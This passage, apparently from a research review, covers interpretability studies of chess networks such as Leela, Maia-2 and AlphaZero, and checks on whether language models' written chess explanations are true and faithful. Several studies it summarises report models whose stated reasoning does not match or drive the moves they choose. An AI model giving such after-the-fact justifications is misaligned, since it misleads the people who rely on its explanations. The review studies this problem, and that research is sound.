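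The best edit, made in the second-to-last layer, reduced the emphasis on stopping the opponent's threats and raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. At the strength that worked best on all 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. The same edit recovered 71.7 percent of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Edits along random directions did much worse.

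The 71.7 percent is hard to interpret because Leela solved none of these puzzles before the edit, so the edit could only raise the score. The rise in the general solve rate is better evidence because it also counts puzzles that Leela stopped solving after the edit. But even general puzzles reward bold moves, so an edit that pushes Leela towards checks and captures might raise the rate without restoring a solution that Leela had already found. The edited Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

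There is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that the edit simply reveals an answer already present in the network. Testing the edit on positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move wins would help. Steering with concepts less directly related to safety also improved the solve rate, though less consistently, so caution may not be the only cause. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements its preference for caution.

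### Whether the training target was wrong

Leela's policy is trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. That search may have ranked the quiet moves higher, in which case the network would only have learned what it was trained to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. This search is a flawed reference for what the network understands, but it is the right one for what the network would have been trained to output.

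At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts visits, and c controls the weight of the second term. If the policy gives a winning sacrifice a low probability, the search visits it rarely at first. Once some visits reveal a win, Q rises and the search returns to the move more often. The search scores checkmates by the rules, without using the network. The share of visits each move receives then becomes the policy's training target.

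On forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of cases. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have trained the policy to play the solution, so the target is not the cause of the mistake. The more likely cause is that caution is usually right in training games and the network applies it too widely. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela learned from searches by an earlier network, so the original targets might have differed slightly, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

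The final layer improves play overall, adding about 600 points to the network's rating. It also helps the full engine on puzzles the network already solves. On forgotten puzzles, however, the engine needs more search to find the solution with the final layer's policy than with the second-last layer's.

### The same network at different ratings

Researchers can make Maia-2 play worse by changing only the ratings in its input, which allows a more direct comparison between what a network encodes and what it plays. *Playing Dumb* examines whether Maia-2 represents less about a position at low ratings or uses the same information differently.

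The study used 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but switches to the best move at some higher rating. It counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as knight forks, and trained linear probes for each concept at each of 11 rating levels.

The probes were about 96 percent accurate at every level. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across levels was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest level were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the network encodes the concepts in nearly the same form throughout.

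This stability is less surprising because a convolutional part of Maia-2 processes the board before the ratings have any influence, and only two transformer blocks follow. Many of the concepts may already be easy to read before the ratings enter. Still, the result is good evidence that low ratings do not make Maia-2 erase these concepts.

To test whether the retained information is enough to choose better moves, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move deals with the concept and the low-rated move does not. They also tried amplifying sparse features associated with each concept, without retraining Maia-2.

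| | No change | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move chosen, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders at ratings where Maia-2 normally misses the best move | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

The 14.4 percent is low partly because the study includes only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating. The large improvement shows what is possible in these positions, but not how much better Maia-2 would play in general.

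### Does retraining reveal knowledge or teach it?

A linear output layer can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it cannot perform a long calculation itself. But it can learn which moves are usually right in its training positions.

The study checked this in two ways. First, the researchers trained the output layers only on activations from the highest rating. These layers still chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time at ratings below 1200, so they did not need to learn features specific to the low-rated activations. Second, the researchers tested each output layer on positions selected for other concepts. From the second-lowest rating band upward, these layers did worse on average than the original output layer, so they had not simply become better at chess.

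Neither check rules out that the retrained layers learned something simpler than the concepts. Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern a single square, for example whether an opposing piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders, so at least 27 of the 71 retrained layers must be for such concepts. In the training positions for the e5 concept, the best move always deals with the piece on e5, usually by capturing it. An output layer could do well by learning to favour captures on e5. Such a layer would also transfer from high to low ratings and do badly on other concepts, just as the retrained layers did.

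The layer would still need to choose the right piece to make the capture, and the activations must contain enough information for that. To measure how much of the improvement comes from retraining the output layer, one could retrain the same layer on a version of Maia-2 with random weights, or on the activations from before the ratings enter. If it did almost as well in either case, the improvement would be little evidence of what information Maia-2 represents at low ratings. Another useful test would include positions where the piece on e5 is poorly defended but capturing it is a mistake.

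Amplifying sparse features is better evidence of existing knowledge, because the original output layer still chooses the moves. The improvement from 14.4 to 42.7 percent is smaller, but the same procedure with random features reached only 16.3 percent. The edit also changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers chose the number of features and the strength of the edit separately for each concept and rating, so some of the improvement may come from this tuning. Even so, Maia-2 must already connect many of these features to suitable moves.

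The original output layer is the same at every rating level and does not receive the ratings directly. If the chosen move changes with the rating, the activations entering that layer must change too. The probes show that this change largely preserves the 172 concepts, but not what else it affects. *Playing Dumb* therefore treats the output layer as a convenient place to recover better moves, not as the place where Maia-2 adjusts its skill.

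All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none requires following a line of play. At low ratings, Maia-2 might still represent every undefended piece but fewer future moves, and these probes could not detect that loss. Patching activations at the squares of future moves at different ratings could test this, preferably in Maia-3, since Maia-2's tokens do not correspond to squares.

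## Validating concepts that no human has named

Probes, concept formulas and scores for sparse features all start from a human-made list of concepts. A network that plays better than any human may use ideas that are not on any such list, which leaves nothing to train a probe on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a possible sign of this in a grandmaster-level chess transformer (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. As with the concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers, the falling scores don't show what, if anything, replaces the human concepts.

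Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract unnamed concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. A revised version appeared in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). The work makes three claims that need separate evidence: a vector in AlphaZero's activations represents a real concept, the concept is new to humans, and the grandmasters learned it. For example, a real concept may already be known to humans, and grandmasters may improve without having learned the concept.

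### From two lines of play to a vector

Without labels to show where a concept is present, Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search rates one line of play above the others. If a concept explains that rating, it should be more strongly present along the top-rated line than along the others.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t half-moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off after j half-moves. The concept vector v is the solution to

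minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

Here T is the length of the preferred line and T̃ is the latest branching point, usually T − 5. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the vector sparse, as the penalty does in McGrath and colleagues' probes. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so in practice the computation needs a margin, for example a difference of at least 1. If a plan is good because it avoids something, the method reverses the inequality. It ignores pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

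Finding such a vector is not in itself evidence of a concept. A preferred line of 15 half-moves gives fewer than 200 inequalities, while the layer the researchers mainly used has 16,384 activations. With so many more unknowns than conditions, a solution would almost always exist even if the activations were random. To count as evidence, the vector must also carry information about positions that were not used to find it.

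Schut and colleagues therefore first tried the optimisation on concepts with known labels. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess post about the study, these were the presence of certain pieces, terms from Stockfish's formula, particular openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of test positions for engines. The method found good vectors from few examples, which supports the optimisation, but the labels made the task easier. For an unnamed concept, the only label is which line the search ranked higher. A line may be better for several reasons at once, such as a safer king and a more active queen, and the vector could then combine them.

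*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies the same contrast to Leela. Poupart trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of positions, one from a preferred line and one from an inferior line, and then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two using the autoencoders' features. The probe's precision was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Good plans in general seem to have little in common, at least in a form that these features capture. This result isn't evidence against the approach of Schut and colleagues, who look for a separate vector for each kind of plan. But the two features that Poupart interprets, which he picked by hand, seem to concern protected pieces and threats by a rook, so they don't help validate unnamed concepts.

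### Teaching a weaker network

To focus on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move. For each vector they found from these positions, they searched for other positions, which they call prototypes, whose preferred and inferior lines satisfy the same inequalities. If the vector represents a concept, a learner should be able to pick up what the prototypes have in common from some of them and apply it to the rest.

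The learner, or student, is an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network. The researchers chose the latest copy that agreed with the finished network, the teacher, on the top move in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained the student on a random part of the prototypes by minimising

Σₓ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where the π's are the two networks' move probabilities in position x and KL measures how far apart they are. They then counted how often the student picked the teacher's move in the remaining prototypes. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

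This filter, with its choice of student, removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the surviving concepts shown in the paper, a student from training step 16,000 made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes and reached a level on the test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions improved much less.

These results are good evidence that the prototypes are useful teaching material. It's less clear that the benefit is specific to the concept. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of the gain must be general. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would show how much.

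The student also never receives the vector. It learns only from the teacher's move probabilities in positions selected using the vector, so its success doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses the vector when it chooses a move. Its success is also weak evidence that the concept is new. If this student resembled the step-16,000 version that Kramnik had found crude, it still had much to learn that human players have known for centuries.

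### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The novelty filter asks whether a vector fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from grandmasters' games. In both cases the activations come from AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues extract a set of basis directions from each collection, uᵃ for AlphaZero's games and uʰ for the human ones, and approximate v by a weighted sum of the first k directions. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

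min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖².

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the vector better. A concept passes only if the score is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so between 17 and 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

As more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new, the researchers counted the independent directions in the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The gap was similar in the policy layer, the other layer in which they looked for concepts. The inputs had almost the same number of directions (728 and 730), so they argue that the gap is not simply due to more varied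 positions. This argument is only partly convincing, because the input count depends on which pieces appear on which squares, and two sets of positions with the same count could still combine the pieces very differently.

The bigger problem is that the filter tests a claim about human knowledge by comparing games. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with ten minutes left on the clock. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, so they might fit those games better even when the concept is familiar to humans. An easy check would be to derive vectors for familiar concepts, such as forks or open files, from the same games and run them through the filter. If most passed, the filter would not be measuring novelty to humans.

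Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, and their claim is more modest than the word "superhuman" suggests. They think AlphaZero often combines known ideas, or applies them in positions where doing so goes against human principles. They fitted a graph relating one of the concepts to labelled concepts, and it linked that concept to having more space and to recapturing pieces. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

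### Four grandmasters

The final test used four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In phase 1, the players chose a move in each puzzle and explained their thinking. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described any concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

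| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3 for these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure chance but is much weaker evidence than the published figures imply.

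In one puzzle, the natural square for White's undeveloped bishop is e3, and the grandmaster moved it there. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. White uses an extra move this way, but so does Black, so the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

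The pawn matters because it helped shelter Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and slowly build an advantage against the weakened king. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. The researchers say that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they were surprised to see it used to prepare a queen sacrifice with no immediate return. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

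The players praised ideas in the puzzles as "clever" and "something new", and one described a useful move as "not natural". Because the players know so much chess, their comments are arguably better evidence of novelty than the filter is. But the comments are weak evidence that the players learned the concepts, since a player can admire a move without being able to find similar ones.

### AlphaZero as its own answer key

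AlphaZero supplied the preferred lines used to derive the concept vectors, the moves the student network learned to copy, and the correct answers to the grandmasters' puzzles. Even the puzzle check that Schut and colleagues describe in the preprint relied on AlphaZero playing against itself. Neither version of the paper mentions a check with another engine.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim being tested. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether someone understands a machine's concept by asking them to predict, for example, whether "superhuman chess concept 23" applies to a new position. In this test, the machine's own value for the concept is the correct answer by definition. Similarly, AlphaZero is the right reference for testing whether the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero, but not whether they learned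 to play better chess.

An independent engine could distinguish between the two. Suppose a recent version of Stockfish, after a long search, rates the grandmaster's bishop move to e3 as highly as AlphaZero's move to g5. Then the grandmaster lost a point without making a mistake, and a match in phase 3 might only mean that they had learned AlphaZero's preferences. If Stockfish rates AlphaZero's move higher in nearly every puzzle, the higher scores reflect better play. Where the engines disagree, it would help to play out both moves many times with several programs, because a single engine may misjudge an unusual long-term plan. Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles, so anyone can check AlphaZero's answers, but they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't rescore the study.

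Agreement with Stockfish would still not explain why the scores rose. After seeing a dozen solutions full of quiet, surprising moves, a player may simply start looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, though Grandmaster 1's score of zero in phase 1 suggests there was room for a change of approach. Randomly splitting the puzzles between phases prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but it doesn't control for a change in what players look for.

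The experiment with the student network used training on random positions as a control, but the one with the grandmasters had none. A control would have been fairly easy to add, since each player studied different concepts. Phase 3 could have included puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. A general readiness to look for odd moves would raise a player's scores on both kinds of puzzle, while learning a concept should mainly raise the score on puzzles for that concept.

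*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another doubt. Strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. The players in the study may have failed the phase 1 puzzles because AlphaZero calculates better, not because they lacked a concept. To test this, a researcher could give the players the critical lines and ask them to choose between moves, or have them sort new positions by concept without choosing a move. If they could already do this before phase 2, the concept was not new to them.

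Schut and colleagues call their human study a proof of concept and say that a larger study would be needed to draw statistical conclusions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) is less careful and cites the study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", which treats all three claims as settled.

Later experiments have included some of the missing controls, but not for concepts extracted from a network. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers about forks and pins in chess. All the workers practised on puzzles and were shown a recommended move after a mistake. One group got no explanations, one got empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous"), and one got informative ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The workers then solved puzzles without help and were scored for speed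 and few mistakes. The average score was 0.110 with no explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.129 with informative ones. The informative group did significantly better than the empty-explanation group, but not than the group with no explanations. Satisfaction ratings hardly differed between the groups. Without the other two groups, neither the scores nor the ratings would have shown how much of the informative group's performance came from practice.

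*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses a design that would work well for validating unnamed concepts. It compares chains of learners that include a machine at the start with chains of only humans. Participants also write down their strategies, so researchers can check both whether people score higher and whether they describe the machine's counterintuitive strategy.

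For professional play, the best comparison comes from Go. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new AI programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it quite plausible that experts can learn from a superhuman program. But the players with access had the whole program to study, and the experiment doesn't show whether they learned a concept, a set of opening moves or just better habits.

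## Checking language models' written explanations of chess moves

A language model can explain in words why it chose a chess move. Researchers can score the explanation separately for truth, move quality and faithfulness. An explanation is true if its statements about the game are correct, which a program can often check against the rules. An engine can evaluate the quality of the move, though its evaluation may be wrong. An explanation is faithful if the stated reason led the model to choose the move. As with other claims about a network, researchers cannot establish this from the rules or an engine's output alone.

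*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 recent studies that use chess to investigate strategic reasoning and found that only five evaluated whether reasoning was faithful. Nine dealt with explanations, and six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful.

### One explanation, scored three ways

Suppose White has a king on g1, a knight on e5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on d8 and pawns on g7 and h7. A language model playing White moves the knight to f7 and writes, "This gives check and attacks the queen."

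Both statements are true under the rules. The move is also good, because Black's only legal reply is to move the king to g8, and White then takes the queen for nothing. If Black also had a bishop on b3, both statements would still be true, but the move would give away the knight, since the bishop could take it on f7. A model can also play a good move for a false reason. In the original position, it might write that the knight attacks a rook on d8.

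To test faithfulness, a researcher could move the queen from d8 to a8, where the check no longer attacks it, and ask the model again. If the model still plays the check and again writes that it attacks the queen, the fork was probably not the reason. If the model switches to another move, the fork may have been the reason, but there are other possibilities. For example, the model may have switched only because the check now loses the knight.

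### Guessing the move from the explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the chosen move. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each of 200 Lichess endgame puzzles and explained it in three styles: a brief explanation, a calculation and a lesson. A program then masked the moves in the text, and a second model, the decoder, predicted the move from the position and the masked explanation.

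The decoder recovered the move that GPT-4.1-mini had chosen in 38 to 40 percent of cases, but the correct move in only 6 to 9 percent. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were poor, because GPT-4.1-mini solved only 7 to 9.5 percent of the puzzles, and a clear explanation of a wrong move should lead the decoder to that move. The result mainly shows that the explanations fit the model's chosen move better than the correct one.

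Even this depends heavily on the decoder. The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini again, but Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move in only 7 to 8 percent of cases, and Qwen3-32B in 6 to 10 percent. GPT-4.1-mini may be better at using the explanations, or it may favour the same move when it sees the same board. Giving it the board without an explanation would help distinguish these possibilities, but Parfenova ran that control only with the other two decoders.

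The masking was also incomplete. In an audit of 60 explanations, 57 percent still mentioned promotion, which can reveal a pawn move. Parfenova therefore added a stricter mask and several controls on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each decoder recovered the chosen move, with the three styles combined.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
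| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the information about the move therefore came from text that named it or nearly did. For Llama, the masked explanations raised the number of correct guesses from 7 to 11 out of 150, which could easily be chance. The decoders were also weak. Except with unmasked explanations, they failed to give a usable move in about half of the cases or more, and each failure counted as a wrong guess. A better decoder might extract more information from the same explanations.

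The explanation from another puzzle controls for the effect of chess-sounding language. If it helped as much as the real explanation, the benefit could not come from anything specific to the position. It didn't help the decoders, and in another experiment it made the model's move rankings worse. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move by the probability it gave to the move's text. With only the board, the model ranked the correct move in its top three in 42 percent of the puzzles used for the brief style and 40 percent of those used for the calculation style. Adding an explanation from another puzzle reduced these figures to 26 and 22 percent. Adding the real explanation, strictly masked, changed them less, to 36 and 42 percent.

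An irrelevant explanation can thus mislead a model that reads it. But Qwen was reading text by GPT-4.1-mini, so this does not show why GPT-4.1-mini chose its move. Recovering a move from its explanation has the same limitation. A reader could recover the move perfectly from a justification invented after the decision, but not from a faithful explanation such as "this looked natural". Parfenova therefore treats recovery as a proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence of it.

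All the models in these experiments are small or older. GPT-4.1-mini's move was legal in only 42 to 59 percent of the puzzles, so many of its explanations were for illegal moves. The results may not hold for models that play well.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) also gave explanations to a second player, but measured how well that player played. A language model described Stockfish's plan for a puzzle in prose, and Stockfish scored the position the second player reached by its probability of winning. When OpenAI's o3 both wrote the descriptions and played, its average score over 100 puzzles rose from 0.62 to 0.81, compared with 0.88 for perfect play. A list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", did not help o3.

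Thirty students also tried puzzles from a chess manual. They averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with o3's descriptions and 0.53 with the manual's own. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy. This is a sensible goal for teaching, but the strategy comes from Stockfish, so the score doesn't show how the language model would choose a move. The score also depends on the reader, since the same description helped some players more than others.

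### Checking commentary claim by claim

Explanations often mix true and false statements. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. Only the first claim is correct. The queen does not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

ACT-Eval uses a language model to split a comment into separate claims. A judge, GPT-5.4, then checks each claim with more than 15 tools, which can list the pieces attacked from a square, play out a line or get an evaluation from Stockfish. The judge also compares the comment with ideas taken from expert annotations. Purely strategic claims that no tool can check do not count towards the error rate.

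Hebbar and colleagues tested 325 position-move pairs. They also measured how well the comments identified bad moves, meaning those that lower the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. They used the F1 score for this, which is a better measure here than accuracy. Of the 265 moves they scored, 224 were sound, so a commentator who never criticised a move would be right 84.5 percent of the time but have an F1 score of 0. The table shows results without chess tools before each arrow and with them after it.

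| Commentator | False claims | F1 for bad moves | Expert ideas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 0.13 → 0.98 | 44.6% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 0.22 → 0.93 | 45.3% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 0.22 → 0.50 | 58.2% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 0.23 → 0.64 | 30.1% → 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (no tools only) | 44.1% | 0.41 | 16.0% |

Making few false claims and judging moves well are clearly different abilities. Without tools, Gemini made the fewest false claims but was poor at spotting bad moves. Qwen3-32B had the highest F1 despite making far more false claims, partly because it criticised 91 moves when only 41 were bad. As Hebbar and colleagues point out, GPT-5.4's near-perfect score with tools mostly shows that it can report an engine's evaluation. The tools did not help it cover more of the experts' ideas.

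The judge makes mistakes too. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of its verdicts and individually agreed with 69 to 83 percent of them, while any two players agreed with each other on 73 to 91 percent. The players agreed with 83 to 94 percent of the judge's "false" verdicts but only 14 to 57 percent of its "true" verdicts. The last range is based on about 15 claims, and some of the disagreement may be over details because the study counted "mostly correct" as incorrect. The judge missed 21 percent of 29 errors that all four players had confidently identified, compared with 48 percent without the tools. The true error rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

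Checking each claim separately is still much more reliable than asking a language model to judge a comment as a whole. Hebbar and colleagues took 264 comments in which ACT-Eval had marked at least half of the claims false. An earlier automatic judge that scores whole comments gave 40 percent of these at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

An error rate also depends on how much a model attempts, so a model that avoids concrete lines could look more accurate without understanding chess better. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports that training on commentary greatly reduced mistakes about the board, but that one variant of the training produced both more attempts at long lines and more illegal sequences of moves.

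None of these scores measures faithfulness, which is whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its decision. Hebbar and colleagues gave the models the move to explain, so the models didn't choose it.

### Rewarding correct reasoning

A program that can check the steps of an explanation can also reward them during training. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first showed two language models examples that compare three candidate moves. The examples give facts such as captures and checks, a likely continuation and a win rate for each move, then name the best one. The fixed format lets a simple program extract the claims and check them against the rules of chess and Stockfish's analysis.

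The models then practised on puzzles, with the reward

R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ.

Here R_form rewards the right format and R_acc rewards a good move. Each rₖ scores one kind of claim from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights wₖ change during training to emphasise the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong. For comparison, other copies of the model were trained without any reward for claims. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

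| Training | Best move found | Average error in stated win rates (0 to 1) | Final move has the highest stated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.5% | 0.35 | 97.8% |
| Practice, no reward for claims | 54.1% | 0.73 | 31.2% |
| Practice, reward for claims | 54.5% | 0.29 | 98.5% |

Without a reward for claims, practice made the model much better at finding moves but made its analysis much worse. In nearly 70 percent of positions, the final move contradicted the model's own comparison, so that comparison cannot have decided the move. The pattern was weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B, where agreement between the final move and the comparison fell to 72.1 percent. Rewarding the claims restored agreement in both models without making their moves worse.

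When the written analysis agrees with the move, that is weaker evidence about how the model chose the move than a contradiction would be, because the model may have chosen the move first and then given it the highest win rate. To test this, a researcher could swap the win rates of two candidate moves in the text and let the model continue. If the win rates determine the move, the model's choice should switch too.

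Other training data can have a similar effect. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on single best moves and another on lines of four to six half-moves with an evaluation. After reinforcement learning, both versions played about equally well, but the one trained on single moves often gave a move unconnected to its reasoning, while the one trained on lines mostly stayed consistent. The researchers call the consistent reasoning faithful, but they measured only whether the answer matched the text. They also used another language model to judge the match, which is less dependable than comparing stated win rates.

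### Deleting the reasons

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether written reasoning affects the move. They used four-in-a-row, in which players take turns filling cells of a 4×9 grid and try to get four in a line. They deleted parts of the text that three language models had written before choosing a move, then had each model choose again using the remaining text.

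| Part deleted | How often the move changed, in the three models |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final decision and the chosen move's analysis, except its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The analysis of the chosen move therefore affects the decision, but almost entirely through the parts about the move and its immediate consequences. Also restoring the deeper lines lowered the figures by at most 2.1 percentage points. So an engine could confirm every move in a long line that had almost no effect on the decision.

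There are two reasons for caution. Deleting all the analysis of a move also removes most mentions of it, so the models may depend on the mention of the move more than on the reason for it. A short remaining paragraph may also contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model reached through the deleted lines. Replacing the reason with a false one but keeping the move would address the first problem. Chen and colleagues studied only one game, but this kind of test would work just as well on chess explanations that a model writes before it commits to a move.

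### Models trained to play and explain

Parfenova's models played too badly for their explanations to be of much use to a chess player. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a model with 4 billion parameters that plays well enough that its explanations could be useful. QUEEN combines a small language model with Leela's network, using added connections that let the language model read Leela's activations.

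During training, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded merged explanations whose predicted line was illegal or which Stockfish rated worse than the original line. They then trained QUEEN on the rest and repeated the process, for a total of seven rounds. QUEEN reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

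On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake in 91.6 percent of cases, but its whole predicted line did so in only 68.8 percent. In about 23 percent of puzzles, it recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a flawed continuation. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. Some of that gap may reflect bias toward its own writing.

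Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to rule out that QUEEN copies Leela's move and then invents a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but not evidence that the explanation is faithful, because QUEEN could choose its own move and still invent the reason. In the example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the text names the best move before giving any reasons, so the written reasons cannot have produced the move, although QUEEN may have represented those reasons internally.

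Some explanations describe another system's reasoning. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) trained a small model on written versions of an expert system's reasoning. The model finds the right answer 48.1 percent of the time. The paper calls the model's explanations "faithful, grounded", but even a perfect account of how the expert system chose a move would not show that the small model chose it in the same way.

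Even if an explanation passes every engine check, the model may not have used the facts in it to choose its move. An accurate probe has the same limit, since it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. If the model wrote the explanation without tools, and the position is unfamiliar enough to rule out memory, the model must be able to work out those facts. If it had tools, the facts may have come from the engine.

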